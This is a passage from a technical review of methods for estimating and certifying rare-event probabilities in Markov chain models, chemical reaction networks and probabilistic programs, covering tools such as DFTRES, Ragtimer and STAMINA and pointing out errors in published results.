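| Production and decay, 40 to 80 molecules within 100 time units | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 3.0 ± 0.03 | – |
| Futile cycle, 50 to 25 molecules within 100 time units | 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 1.8 ± 0.08 | – |
| Yeast polarization, 0 to 50 molecules within 20 seconds | ≈ 1.20 × 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 1.7 ± 0.05 | – |
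| Example computer system fails within 1 time unit | 2.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 ± 0.001 | 2.2 ± 0.05 | 2.2 ± 0.05 | 2.2 ± 0.03 |
| Avionics system fails within 1 time unit | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 0.89 ± 0.2 | 0.97 ± 0.07 | 1.1 ± 0.08 |

Most of these estimates are good. For the first event, ordinary simulation would need about ten trillion runs to match FIG's interval of about 2% either way, and DFTRES is about a thousand times more precise than FIG. Longer runs usually narrow the intervals roughly as theory predicts, by a factor equal to the square root of the increase in running time. FIG's interval for the first event was 10% either way after one minute, and running thirty times as long should narrow it by a factor of 5.5, to about 1.8%.

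Fault trees suit importance sampling better than splitting. The most likely failures take only a few steps, so FIG and modes could not derive a useful importance function and used ordinary simulation instead. After one minute, FIG's result for the avionics system was 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ ± 10⁻⁵, an interval that extends below zero.

The table makes the tools look slightly more accurate than they would be in practice. Developers could supply custom commands for each problem, and where these changed the result by 15% or more, the organisers printed whichever result was closer to the reference value, a choice that a user who doesn't know the answer can't make. Almost all the results from FIG and modes on queues and chemical reactions come from custom commands.

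Across all four time limits, the simulators produced 92 intervals, of which about five should miss the true value at 95% confidence. Nine clearly exclude the reference value, even allowing for rounding, and the size of some of these misses is more worrying than their number. One of the nine looks like a misprint, because StormDFTRES's result for the avionics system is 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ after ten minutes but 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ after five and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ after thirty. Readers can check this by rerunning the experiments with the package that Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2023) published for the *QComp 2023 Competition Report*.

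### A narrow interval in the wrong place

DFTRES estimated the probability of an overflow within 565 time units at 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹. The true value is 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is about seven times the estimate and differs from it by about 15 times the interval's half-width. Three shorter DFTRES runs also gave results near 10⁻⁸, while FIG and modes agreed with the true value.

The two events above it in the table suggest why. Within 565 time units, the queue can empty and refill many times, and each refill is another chance to overflow, so an overflow at any point is 98 times as likely as one before the queue first empties. DFTRES estimated the probability of the latter almost perfectly, but its estimate for the former was only 14 times as high. Its altered probabilities probably drive runs straight to an overflow, so runs that first refill many times without overflowing hardly ever appear.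 Andriushchenko and colleagues do not explain this result, but they describe the tool's methods as best suited to targets that can be reached in a few unlikely steps.

The pump example shows how an unbiased method can produce such an error. Suppose a power surge at start-up destroys both pumps in nine jobs out of a million, which raises the true risk to 10⁻⁵. If the simulator leaves the surge's probability unchanged while raising the others to ½, 99 out of 100 experiments with 1,150 runs contain no surge and give about 10⁻⁶ ± 10%. In the remaining one, a surge counts as a whole failure and pushes the estimate to almost 10⁻³. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are ten times too low. The interval doesn't reveal this error, because the simulator calculates it from the spread among the sampled runs.

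An interval that widens with more simulation time is a warning sign that the estimate may be wrong. For the overflow probability that DFTRES estimated incorrectly, the half-width rose from 10⁻⁹ after five minutes to 5 × 10⁻⁹ after thirty, which suggests that the longer simulation included a few runs with unusually large weights. An interval can also widen when the estimate is accurate. For the first event in the table, the half-width from modes quadrupled between ten and thirty minutes, although the estimate stayed accurate.

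The Clopper–Pearson method works on counts of failures, so it does not apply to weighted runs. A sound interval for an average of unequal numbers requires an upper limit on those numbers. In the surge example that limit is 1, and Hoeffding's inequality, of which the Okamoto bound is a special case, gives the correct but useless interval [0, 0.04] for 1,150 runs. Budde and colleagues faced a similar obstacle with expected rewards, where a run too rare to appear in the sample may carry an enormous reward. They proved that very large rewards can be safely ignored in every finite discrete-time Markov chain, given limits on certain parameters, but found the construction impractical. For practical use, they propose a statistically guaranteed lower bound.

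### How Ragtimer builds a lower bound

Ragtimer avoids sampling error by adding up the probability of runs that it knows will reach the target. Taylor, Israelsen and Zhang (2023), in *Cycle and Commute*, describe the procedure for chemical reaction networks, where a state is a list of molecule counts:

1. Find some short sequences of reactions that lead from the initial state to the target. These are the seed traces.
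2. Insert other reactions that are possible all along a seed trace, to obtain parallel traces that also reach the target.
3. Add cycles, such as the production and decay of one molecule, which return to the state where they began.
4. Redirect every reaction left out so far to an absorbing state, which the run can never leave and which does not count as the target.
5. Pass the resulting partial model to a model checker such as PRISM, which computes the probability of reaching the target in time.

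The result is a lower bound because the fourth step assumes that unexplored states contribute nothing to the probability. Ragtimer needs the cycles and parallel traces because a single trace has a tiny probability. In the production-and-decay model, one seed trace gave 1.03 × 10⁻¹⁶, and another 43 raised this only to 1.34 × 10⁻¹⁶. The full procedure gave 2.99 × 10⁻⁷ in 23 seconds. The true value is 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound ratio is 1.02. States in this model differ only in the number of molecules of one species, so a partial model with about a hundred states contains almost every route from 40 molecules to 80.

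The lower bounds for the other two chemical models were very loose. In QComp, Ragtimer's bound for the futile cycle was 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸, too low by a factor of 60 billion. Its bound for yeast polarization was 2.3 × 10⁻²⁸, while the reference value was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. With their best settings, Taylor and colleagues got somewhat tighter bounds of 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the futile cycle and 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ for yeast polarization.

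A partial model loses probability to its absorbing state at every step, and the losses compound. In the futile cycle, the shortest trace to the target has 49 reactions, but at the model's reaction rates, a typical run of 100 time units has more than 400. If a partial model lost a tenth of the remaining probability at each of 400 steps, only 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ would be left. In the yeast model, even the shortest trace has at least 100 reactions, and the molecule counts have no upper limit.

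The futile cycle is an easy model, however, with only 400 possible states. It has two enzyme molecules, each either free or bound, and 100 other molecules that switch between two forms. A general-purpose model checker can store and analyse all of these states, so Ragtimer's result reflects its search method and is weak evidence of how hard the probability is to certify.

None of these lower bounds can prove that a risk is below a given limit, since the true probability could be anywhere from the bound up to 1. Even the tight bound for production and decay could only prove that a design breaks a limit such as 10⁻⁷, although an engineer could also see from the traces how it does so.

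### Later bounds and the estimates they contradict

Ahmadi, Buecherl and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-Event Guided Analysis of Infinite-State Chemical Reaction Networks*, obtained much better lower bounds by selecting ranges of molecule counts instead of individual traces. For a given trace length K, a constraint solver finds a range for each species wide enough to include every trace that reaches the target in at most K reactions. Storm then analyses all the states within those ranges and sends any reaction that leaves them to a sink. A run that takes a detour to the target therefore still counts towards the bound if it stays within the ranges. If the bound is still too low, the procedure repeats with a larger K.

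They compared their method with STAMINA-Storm, which keeps the states a run is most likely to visit. Each experiment had a 30-minute limit. The table adds Ragtimer's best results from *Cycle and Commute*.

| Model | Simulation estimate | Ragtimer | Ahmadi and colleagues | STAMINA-Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futile cycle | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.54 × 10⁻⁷ (0.7 s) | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ (1.4 s) |
| Motility regulation in bacteria | 2.16 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ (8 s) | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ (595 s) |
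| Yeast polarization | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.66 × 10⁻⁶ (1,724 s) | none, even in 24 hours |
| Genetic circuit 0x8E | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | – | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ (1,575 s) | none |

The new method reaches its limit on the genetic circuit, which has 18 species. The lower bound is about 1/500 of the estimate, even though the partial model had 33 million states and transitions. The bound is loose because the event's probability is spread over too many states, not because the event is rare, since it is the most likely of the four.

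In each of the first three rows, at least one certified lower bound is higher than the simulation estimate. The excess is 2% for the futile cycle, which rounding the estimate could explain. It is 12% for motility regulation, whose estimate comes from ten million weighted runs, and 35% for yeast polarization. Ahmadi and colleagues use the estimates as baselines and note only that the bounds have the same order of magnitude.

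The yeast result suggests that the mismatch in the QComp table, where modes gave 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ± 5 × 10⁻⁸ against a reference of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, comes from the reference rather than from modes. The reference is itself an estimate, close to the 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ ± 5 × 10⁻⁸ that Roh, Gillespie and Petzold obtained by importance sampling in 2010. If their estimate and the modes estimate describe the same model, the lower bound of 1.66 × 10⁻⁶ rules out the older one. In a separate test by Taylor and colleagues, STAMINA gave a lower bound of 1.64 × 10⁻⁶, which also supports the modes estimate.

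A difference between versions of the model could also explain the conflict. The groups behind the later results overlap and may have shared one version, and a single changed reaction rate in it would be enough to shift the probability. If the versions match, the most likely cause is the older study's choice of altered probabilities. *Weighted next reaction method and parameter selection for efficient simulation* (2011) notes that the original weighted method for chemical reactions offered no way to choose them well, and that a refinement relied on trial and error. Ahmadi and colleagues likewise warn that results can be highly sensitive to these settings. Even the estimates from modes may have started too low. They rose from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ after one minute to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ after thirty, and the five-minute interval, as printed, ends at 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, below the certified lower bound.

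Ordinary simulation can also mislead on this model. Taylor and colleagues never observed the event in more than 500,000 PRISM runs and concluded that its probability was below 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴, the smallest number the software could represent. But an event with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ would fail to occur in 500,000 runs about 43% of the time. From 500,000 runs without the event, one can conclude only that its probability is below 6 × 10⁻⁶, at 95% confidence.

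Newer simulation methods work on more kinds of models but still produce estimates rather than sound bounds. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) covers models whose delays aren't exponentially distributed. Its method searches backwards from the target states to build an importance function that accounts for elapsed time. *Tracking large chemical reaction networks and rare events by neural networks* (2025) uses neural networks to estimate rare-event probabilities in the Schlögl system, a chemical model that can settle into either of two stable states.

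Certified upper bounds are harder to get than lower ones for all these chemical models except the small futile cycle. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that an upper bound on reaching the target is 1 minus a lower bound on staying away from it. To prove a risk below 10⁻⁶, a partial model therefore has to capture at least 99.9999% of everything that could happen within the time limit. A good lower bound only has to capture the failing runs, which together have a probability of around one in a million, so a search for routes to the target leaves the upper bound close to 1. Taylor and colleagues used STAMINA, which keeps the most likely states, and after two days of computation got an upper bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for yeast polarization, 14 times the lower bound.

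## Reported bounds for infinite and very large Markov chains

STAMINA, the tool behind the two-day computation for yeast polarization, analyses Markov chains with infinitely many states or far too many to store. It truncates the chain, keeping a finite part and assuming the worst about the rest. Unlike Ragtimer, it gives an upper bound as well as a lower one.

### How truncation gives two bounds

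Suppose a machine has one open fault. The next thing to happen is a repair with probability 0.9, a new fault with probability 0.0999996, or a breakdown with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷. The same probabilities apply as long as any fault is open, and the machine is safe once none is. Since faults can pile up without limit, the chain has infinitely many states. Truncation proceeds as follows:

1. Explore the likely states, here those with at most N open faults.
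2. Redirect every transition that leaves them to a single absorbing state.
3. Solve the resulting finite chain with an ordinary model checker.
4. Take the probability of a breakdown as the lower bound, as if no absorbed run ever broke down.
5. Add the probability of ending in the absorbing state to get the upper bound, as if every absorbed run broke down.

| Most open faults kept (N) | Lower bound | Absorbed probability | Upper bound | Bound ratio |
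|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 4.84 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0110 | 0.0110 | 23,000 |
| 4 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 270 |
| 6 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 |
| 7 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 |

The bound width always equals the absorbed probability, so a risk can be certified as below 10⁻⁶ only if the behaviour left out has a total probability below 10⁻⁶, as with the chemical models. In this example the limit is about half that, because the breakdowns already found account for the other half. The lower bound is within 4% of the true value at N = 2, but the upper bound doesn't drop below 10⁻⁶ until N = 7.

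This problem comes from the worst-case assumption in the last step, which counts a run that leaves the kept states with eight open faults as a breakdown, even though it will almost certainly recover. A certificate for the infinite chain avoids this. It can assign each state 5 × 10⁻⁷ times its number of open faults, and assign 1 to a breakdown. These values pass the same check as the pump's certificate, so the risk from one open fault is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Such a simple formula rarely exists for a realistic model, whereas truncation requires no insight into the model.

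### What STAMINA has reported

STAMINA (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) works on continuous-time chains and events with a time limit. As it explores the chain, it estimates the probability of reaching each state. The initial state has an estimate of 1, and each state's estimate is divided among its successors in proportion to their transition rates. Where the estimate falls below a threshold, STAMINA stops exploring and redirects the transitions to the absorbing state. PRISM then computes the two bounds. If they are too far apart, STAMINA divides the threshold by 1,000 and explores further, skipping paths on which the event has already happened or become impossible.

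The estimates don't account for how long the chain stays in each state, but they are used only to choose which states to keep. PRISM computes the bounds from the truncated chain with its real rates, so poor estimates make the bounds wide but not wrong.

One benchmark is a genetic toggle switch, a pair of genes that suppress each other. The bounds were on the probability that the switch turns on by mistake within 2,100 seconds, roughly one *E. coli* cell cycle. They were [0, 0.70] with 182 states, [0.0088, 0.0604] with 2,438 states, and [0.0131, 0.0136] with 4,284 states. The three rounds took less than four seconds in total.

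The least likely event in the 2019 tables is a robot crossing a 64-by-64 grid within 100 time units while keeping in regular contact with its base. A janitor who can block the robot wanders over a grid up to 1,024 times as wide. On the largest grid, their positions can combine in about 18 trillion ways, of which STAMINA kept 2.27 million. After about 13 minutes, STAMINA bounded the probability of success between 1.46 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.68 × 10⁻⁴.

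Neupane and colleagues compared STAMINA with INFAMY, an older tool that explores every path to the same depth, however unlikely the path. INFAMY needed 5.09 million states and 28 minutes for the robot, and reported 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with a precision of 10⁻³. That precision is nearly seven times the value itself, so the result doesn't rule out a probability of zero. The state counts differed most on a model of a server that polls 20 stations, for which INFAMY stored 31 million states and STAMINA stored 113,000. The event in question already holds in that model's initial state, so neither tool needed that many states, and the next version of STAMINA solved the problem with one.

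STAMINA 2.0, from 2022, was a response to poor results on 0x8E, the 18-species genetic circuit from the rare-event comparison. In *STAMINA 2.0*, Roberts, Neupane and colleagues traced these results to paths that return to a state the tool has already explored. The earlier version left the returning probability in that state instead of passing it on to the state's successors, so it cut off likely states. STAMINA 2.0 passes that probability on and lowers its threshold in much smaller steps, by a factor of 1.25 at a time. For one change of the circuit's inputs, the bounds on the probability of an unwanted switch in its output tightened from [0.0060, 0.9218] to [0.0166, 0.0168]. On the input changes where both versions reached the desired width, STAMINA 2.0 needed about 90% fewer states and 90% less time.

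In *STAMINA in C++*, Jeppson, Volk and colleagues (2023) rewrote the tool to use Storm instead of PRISM and ran both implementations on the same machine. The table combines some of their results with those from 2019.

| Event | Year and model checker | States | Time | Certified bounds | Width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle switch turns on by mistake | 2019, PRISM | 4,284 | 4 s | [0.0131, 0.0136] | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.04 |
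| Robot reaches the far corner | 2019, PRISM | 2.27 million | 13 min | [1.46 × 10⁻⁴, 1.68 × 10⁻⁴] | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.15 |
| First of two linked queues fills up (capacity 4,095) | 2023, Storm | 42,469 | 7 s | [0.499263, 0.499270] | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00001 |
| Two of five linked queues grow long | 2023, Storm | 1.90 million | 10 min | [0.8196, 0.8198] | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0003 |
| Circuit 0x8E switches by mistake | 2023, PRISM | 3.53 million | 56 min | [0.0166, 0.0168] | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 |
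| Same | 2023, Storm | 2.48 million | 47 min | [0.0165, 0.0201] | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1.22 |

All three papers set the target width at 10⁻³. For the robot, an answer of [0, 10⁻³] would have met that target. The reported ratio of 1.15 is much better because the first version lowered its threshold in large steps. The Storm implementation missed the target on five of the circuit's twelve input changes because the tool stops after ten rounds. When Jeppson and colleagues lifted that limit for two of those five, each reached a width just below 10⁻³ in under 80 minutes.

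Since no run had a smaller target width, the tables don't show how small a width STAMINA can reach. A width of 10⁻⁶ is probably within reach for the toggle switch, because its last round of exploration cut the width a hundredfold while adding only three quarters more states. The circuit is harder, since cutting the width by a factor of about four took about 65% more time on the two input changes without the limit. At that rate, a width of 10⁻⁶ would take around 13 hours, provided that the states fit in memory. This forecast is weak because it rests on two data points, and because the two-day run on the yeast model ended with a width still well above 10⁻⁶. In 2023, Jeppson and colleagues listed rare events and widths of 10⁻⁷ as future work.

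### Choosing states by the target event

Keeping the likely states is wasteful if only the lower bound matters, because a run towards a rare event soon leaves them. In *Analysis of Markov Jump Processes under Terminal Constraints*, Backenköhler, Bortolussi and colleagues (2020) instead keep the states that the chain probably passes through when the event happens. Conditional on the event, the probability of being in a given state at a given time is proportional to the probability of getting from the start to that state by that time, multiplied by the probability of getting from there to the target in the time left.

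To avoid calculating these two probabilities for every state, the method starts with a coarse version of the model. It divides the states into large square blocks and treats all states within a block as equally likely. It then drops every block whose conditional probability stays below a threshold, splits each remaining block in half along every dimension, and repeats the calculation. Once the blocks have shrunk to single states, the result is an ordinary truncation of the original model. The assumption that states within a block are equally likely therefore affects which states are kept, but not whether the bound is valid.

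The main test has two kinds of molecule, each appearing at random at an average rate of one per time unit. The event is having at least 64 of each after 20 time units, when 20 of each would be typical. The two counts are independent, so the exact probability, 1.86 × 10⁻²⁹, is easy to calculate.

Backenköhler and colleagues started with an area of 25,600 states and write that a fifth of them captures over 99.6% of this probability. Their detailed results are better. A final truncation of 2,354 states (9%) gave a lower bound 0.4% below the exact value, and one of 3,898 states reduced the gap to one part in ten million. Including the blocks from all earlier rounds, that run handled 5,450 states, about a fifth of the original area.

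The bound ratio of 1.004 shows that lower bounds can be tight even for events this rare. The method does not give a useful upper bound because, like Ragtimer's search for routes to the target, it leaves out too many likely states. The lower bound is also rigorous only up to the error of the numerical integration. Backenköhler and colleagues did not bound this error, but the lower bound's agreement with the exact value suggests that it was small.

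The test was also easy, with two dimensions that don't interact. The same paper applies the method to two genetic switches and to an epidemic with three changing counts, but doesn't report how tight the bounds on those events are. More dimensions would make the problem much harder, because extending a truncation by 50% in every direction multiplies the number of states by 2.25 with two species and by about 1,500 with 18.

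### Bounding the error in advance

An absorbing state is unsuitable for long-run probabilities, such as the share of time a cell spends with a gene switched off. A chain that can leave the kept states eventually will, and the absorbed probability rises to 1. In *State space truncation with quantified errors for accurate solutions*, Cao, Terebus and Liang (2017) instead delete the transitions that lead out, so the chain stays within the kept states.

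They bound the resulting error by sorting states into levels by the total number of molecules, counted in their smallest building blocks, and cutting off every level above N. In a system that doesn't grow forever, molecules eventually break down faster than new ones appear. If each level above N is at most r times as likely as the one below it, their total probability is at most r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r) times that of level N. When r is below ½, this factor is less than 1, so the probability of level N is an upper bound on everything left out. They also prove that truncation never lowers the probability of a remaining level, so the value computed for level N on the truncated chain is still an upper bound.

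Cao and colleagues tested this on four networks. The largest, a model of a genetic switch in a virus, has 11 species and 50 reactions. Its boundary probabilities were below 10⁻³⁰, so truncation error need not prevent the study of rare events in such a model. The paper gives no certified bounds for particular events, but its theorems imply two-sided bounds on the long-run probability of a level. Apart from numerical error in the solution, the true value would lie between the computed value minus the truncation error and the computed value.

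The condition on r is easy to overlook. In a model of a single gene, the true error for the protein exceeded the boundary probability even at high limits, so the boundary probability alone was not a valid bound. It had to be multiplied by six to cover the error.

The same paper gives a version of the bound that does not require solving the chain. It assumes that production always runs at its highest possible rate and breakdown at its lowest, which reduces the bound to a formula but makes it looser. In the single-gene model, the average number of messenger molecules is 10, but the formula must use the permitted maximum of 64. This gives an expected protein count of about 6,400 instead of 1,000, so the bound is useless unless the limit is well above 6,400, although a limit of 2,580 is ample in practice.

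Ballif, Pfeiffer and Ruess (2025), in *A partition method for bounding continuous-time Markov chain models*, apply a similar idea to events with a time limit. They sort states into levels and construct a simpler chain that moves only between levels. From each level, the simpler chain moves up at least as fast as the original ever can, and down no faster than the original's slowest rate. They prove that the two chains can run side by side with the simpler one never at a lower level than the original. The probability that the simpler chain exceeds level N before the deadline is therefore an upper bound on the same probability for the original. Since the simpler chain has one dimension, solving it takes little computation even with thousands of levels.

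The choice of levels can determine whether the bound is useful. In the paper's three-species example, one reaction turns two molecules of the first species into three of the second. If the level is the total number of molecules, this reaction raises it at a rate that grows with the square of the number of molecules. The simple chain then reaches infinity in finite time, whatever the reaction rates. Counting each molecule of the first species twice solves the problem, because the two molecules consumed then count as four and the three produced count as three, so the reaction lowers the level.

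This method produces an upper bound on the truncation error before anyone solves the full model. Solving the truncated model afterwards would give certified lower and upper bounds on an event's probability, but Ballif and colleagues did not do this. The error is the probability that the weighted number of molecules exceeds N before the deadline, so the method could also certify directly that exceeding N is rare. The evidence so far is limited to one network in three dimensions, with errors of 0.1 and 0.01. Smaller errors would require only a higher N, which would add little computation for the simple chain but would enlarge the truncated model. The paper doesn't compare its bounds with the true probabilities of exceeding N, so the bound ratios are unknown.

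## Reported bounds on assertion failures in probabilistic programs

A formula that covers all states at once, like the one for the machine with open faults, can give a much tighter upper bound than truncation. Analysers of probabilistic programs search for such formulas automatically. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also makes random choices. An assertion is a condition that should hold at some point in the code, and a run fails if it violates the assertion. (Programs that also condition on observed data require other methods.)

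*Quantitative Analysis of Assertion Violations in Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020; presented at the PLDI conference in 2021) reported upper bounds far below one in a million, each computed in under two seconds. It compares most of these bounds with older bounds but none with the true probabilities, although several of the programs are simple enough to work out the true probability by hand.

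### The tortoise and the hare

One of the programs simulates a race to position 100. The tortoise starts at 40 and the hare at 0. In each round the tortoise moves one step, while the hare either jumps two steps or rests, with probability ½ each. The loop runs while both positions are at most 99. The assertion after it requires the tortoise to have reached 100, so it fails if the hare gets there first.

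To bound its probability, the analyser looks for a function f(x, y) of the two positions that meets three conditions:

1. f is never negative.
2. f is at least 1 wherever the assertion fails, which means x ≤ 99 and y ≥ 100.
3. During the race, f is never smaller than its expected value one round later: f(x, y) ≥ ½ f(x + 1, y + 2) + ½ f(x + 1, y).

Under the third condition, the average of f over all runs never rises above its starting value. Every failing run contributes at least 1 to that average, so the probability of failure is at most f(40, 0). The pump's certificate works the same way but lists a number for each state instead of giving a formula.

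Wang and colleagues look for a function of the form f(x, y) = exp(ax + by + c), since the risk in such programs often falls exponentially as the variables move away from failure. The best choice for the race is a ≈ −1.187, b ≈ 0.857 and c ≈ 31.79. With these values, a jump multiplies f by 100/59 and a rest multiplies it by 18/59. The two factors average 1, so the third condition holds. (The paper's main text gives b as 4.26, which breaks this condition, but its appendix has 0.85.) If the hare wins at the last possible moment, at x = 99 and y = 100, f equals 1. At the start f equals exp(−15.697), so the hare wins with probability at most 1.52 × 10⁻⁷.

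How close is that to the truth? The hare needs 50 jumps to reach 100, and the tortoise needs 60 rounds. A fiftieth jump in round 60 comes too late, because the tortoise reaches 100 in the same round and the assertion holds. The hare therefore wins only if it makes at least 50 jumps in the first 59 rounds, which is the probability of at least 50 heads in 59 coin tosses:

[C(59, 50) + C(59, 51) + … + C(59, 59)] / 2⁵⁹ ≈ 2.63 × 10⁻⁸

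The bound ratio is 5.8. Much of the slack arises because f is an exponential, so it is never zero. When the tortoise is at 99 and the hare is at 98, the hare can no longer win, but f is still 0.18. That outcome is five times as likely as exactly 50 jumps in 59 rounds, so it adds a lot to the average. The resulting number is the Chernoff bound for coin tosses, which the analyser derives from the program text alone.

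A sixfold gap between the bound and the true probability can decide whether a design meets a threshold of one in a million. If the tortoise starts at 37, the hare's true chance is 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold, but the best bound of this form is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A start at 38 also puts the true chance below the threshold and the bound above it. From 39 onwards, both meet the threshold.

### Turning the search into a convex problem

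The third condition has to hold for every pair of positions during the race. Dividing both sides by f(x, y) removes the positions and leaves

½ exp(a + 2b) + ½ exp(a) ≤ 1.

The left side is convex in a and b. Minimising the bound under such constraints is a convex optimisation problem, so any local optimum is also global and standard solvers find it quickly.

In longer programs, each point in the code has its own coefficients, and the variables do not always cancel. A condition then has to hold throughout a region defined by linear inequalities, which may be unbounded. Wang and colleagues split each region into a bounded part with finitely many corners and a set of directions in which it is unbounded. They prove that it is enough to check the condition at the corners and check that the exponents don't grow in the unbounded directions. The problem stays convex, so for programs with linear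 updates the algorithm can get as close as desired to the best bound of this form. They therefore call the algorithm complete, but the best exponential bound may still be far from the true probability.

A second algorithm in the same paper first finds a linear function that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step, then uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, to convert it into an exponential. The algorithm has a better theoretical guarantee on running time, yet it took between 41 and 127 seconds on the benchmarks. Its bounds are also looser. For the race, it gives 9.08 × 10⁻⁴, about 34,000 times the true value.

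### Twenty-seven bounds and some true values

The complete algorithm produced 27 upper bounds on nine programs, ranging from 7.4 × 10⁻² down to a reported 10⁻³²³⁰, and 22 of them are below one in a million. Earlier methods produced bounds for 24 of the same problems, of which 11 are below one in a million.

The four smallest entries appear to contain a conversion error, as if somebody had converted powers of e to powers of ten by halving the exponents instead of multiplying them by 0.434. For the smallest, the formula in the paper's appendix gives exp(−6454), or about 10⁻²⁸⁰³. The difference doesn't matter in practice at this scale, but it shows that a published number can be wrong even if its certificate is valid.

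The table sets some of the bounds beside earlier ones and beside true values calculated from the program texts.

| Failure event | Earlier bound | Wang and colleagues | True value | Bound ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting five different coupons takes over 100 draws | 6.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 69,000 |
| Random walk with upward drift takes over 500 steps to get from 0 to 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 35 |
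| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 35 | – | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 40 | – | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 45 | – | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 |
| Random walk with downward drift climbs from 10 to above 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 1.004 |

The ratio depends much more on whether the failure probability is close to an exponential function of the program's state than on how small it is. In the last row, the walk moves down two or up one with equal probability, and its chance of passing 1,000 is almost exactly an exponential function of its position. The bound is therefore nearly exact, even though the earlier bound was too high by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

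The template fits the coupon program poorly. Each draw gives one of five coupons at random, and nearly all long runs are spent waiting for the fifth. At a given time, the true risk of running out of draws is only five times higher with no coupons than with four. But the template's exponent must be linear in the number of coupons, so it falls by the same amount for each one, and f drops by a factor of about 500 by the fourth. The resulting bound is 86 times tighter than the earlier one but still too loose to certify a true risk of one in a billion.

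One program simulates a robot that makes imprecise moves, and its assertion fails if the robot's position is at least 2.0 units above its expected value. The upper bound on the probability of failure improved from 1.62 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.78 × 10⁻⁷, but the paper gives neither a true value nor a lower bound, so the reported figures don't show how tight the new bound is.

All the programs are small, with a handful of variables and linear updates, and some have few enough states for an ordinary model checker. The race has fewer than 2,000 reachable states, so Storm or PRISM could compute the hare's chance almost exactly. Unlike model checking, finding a certificate takes no more computation for a longer race. With the finish line at ten million, the optimisation would have the same few unknowns, while a model checker would have to handle trillions of states. The formula also bounds the risk from every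 position at once.

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues needs an invariant for each point in the code, meaning a condition that every reachable state satisfies there, such as x ≤ 99. They wrote the invariants by hand and note that other tools can generate them. The running times of under two seconds therefore exclude this step, which could be difficult for a larger program. A wrong invariant would invalidate the bound.

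### Lower bounds and faulty hardware

As with the pump, reversing the third condition isn't enough to get a lower bound. For example, suppose a walk starts at 1, moves down with probability ⅓ and up with probability ⅔, and stops if it reaches 0. It stops with probability ½, but the constant function f = 1 satisfies the reversed condition and would give a false lower bound of 1.

Wang and colleagues exclude such functions by requiring the program to end with probability 1 and f to be bounded. They proved by hand that their benchmark programs end. The constraints are also no longer convex, so the algorithm replaces them with stricter linear ones. The resulting bound is still valid but can be looser.

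The paper uses lower bounds to show that a program probably finishes without a hardware fault. In one example, a random walk starts at 1 and must reach 100, moving up with probability ¾ and down with probability ¼. Each step has a 10⁻⁷ chance of a fault that ends the run. The results table gives a lower bound of 0.999984 on the probability of success, which would put the risk of a fault at no more than 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. This is wrong for the program as printed, because the walk gains half a unit per step on average and so needs an average of 198 steps, which makes the true risk 1.98 × 10⁻⁵. The paper's worked example does give the correct bound, exp(−1.98 × 10⁻⁵), which is practically exact. All three table entries for this program match an average of 160 steps, which is the average for a walk that starts at 20.

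Only one of the hardware programs has earlier results for comparison. It runs nested loops with 15,380 operations, each failing with probability 10⁻⁷. The lower bound on the probability of success is 0.998463, which is the exact value for the simplified program that Wang and colleagues analysed. The corresponding upper bound on failure is 1.5 × 10⁻³, compared with 5.1 × 10⁻³ and 7.2 × 10⁻³ from two earlier methods.

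Bounds like these are tight because faults are so rare that the risk nearly equals the expected number of steps multiplied by the fault rate. None of the hardware examples has a risk as low as one in a million. The random walk would need a fault rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per step to reach that level.

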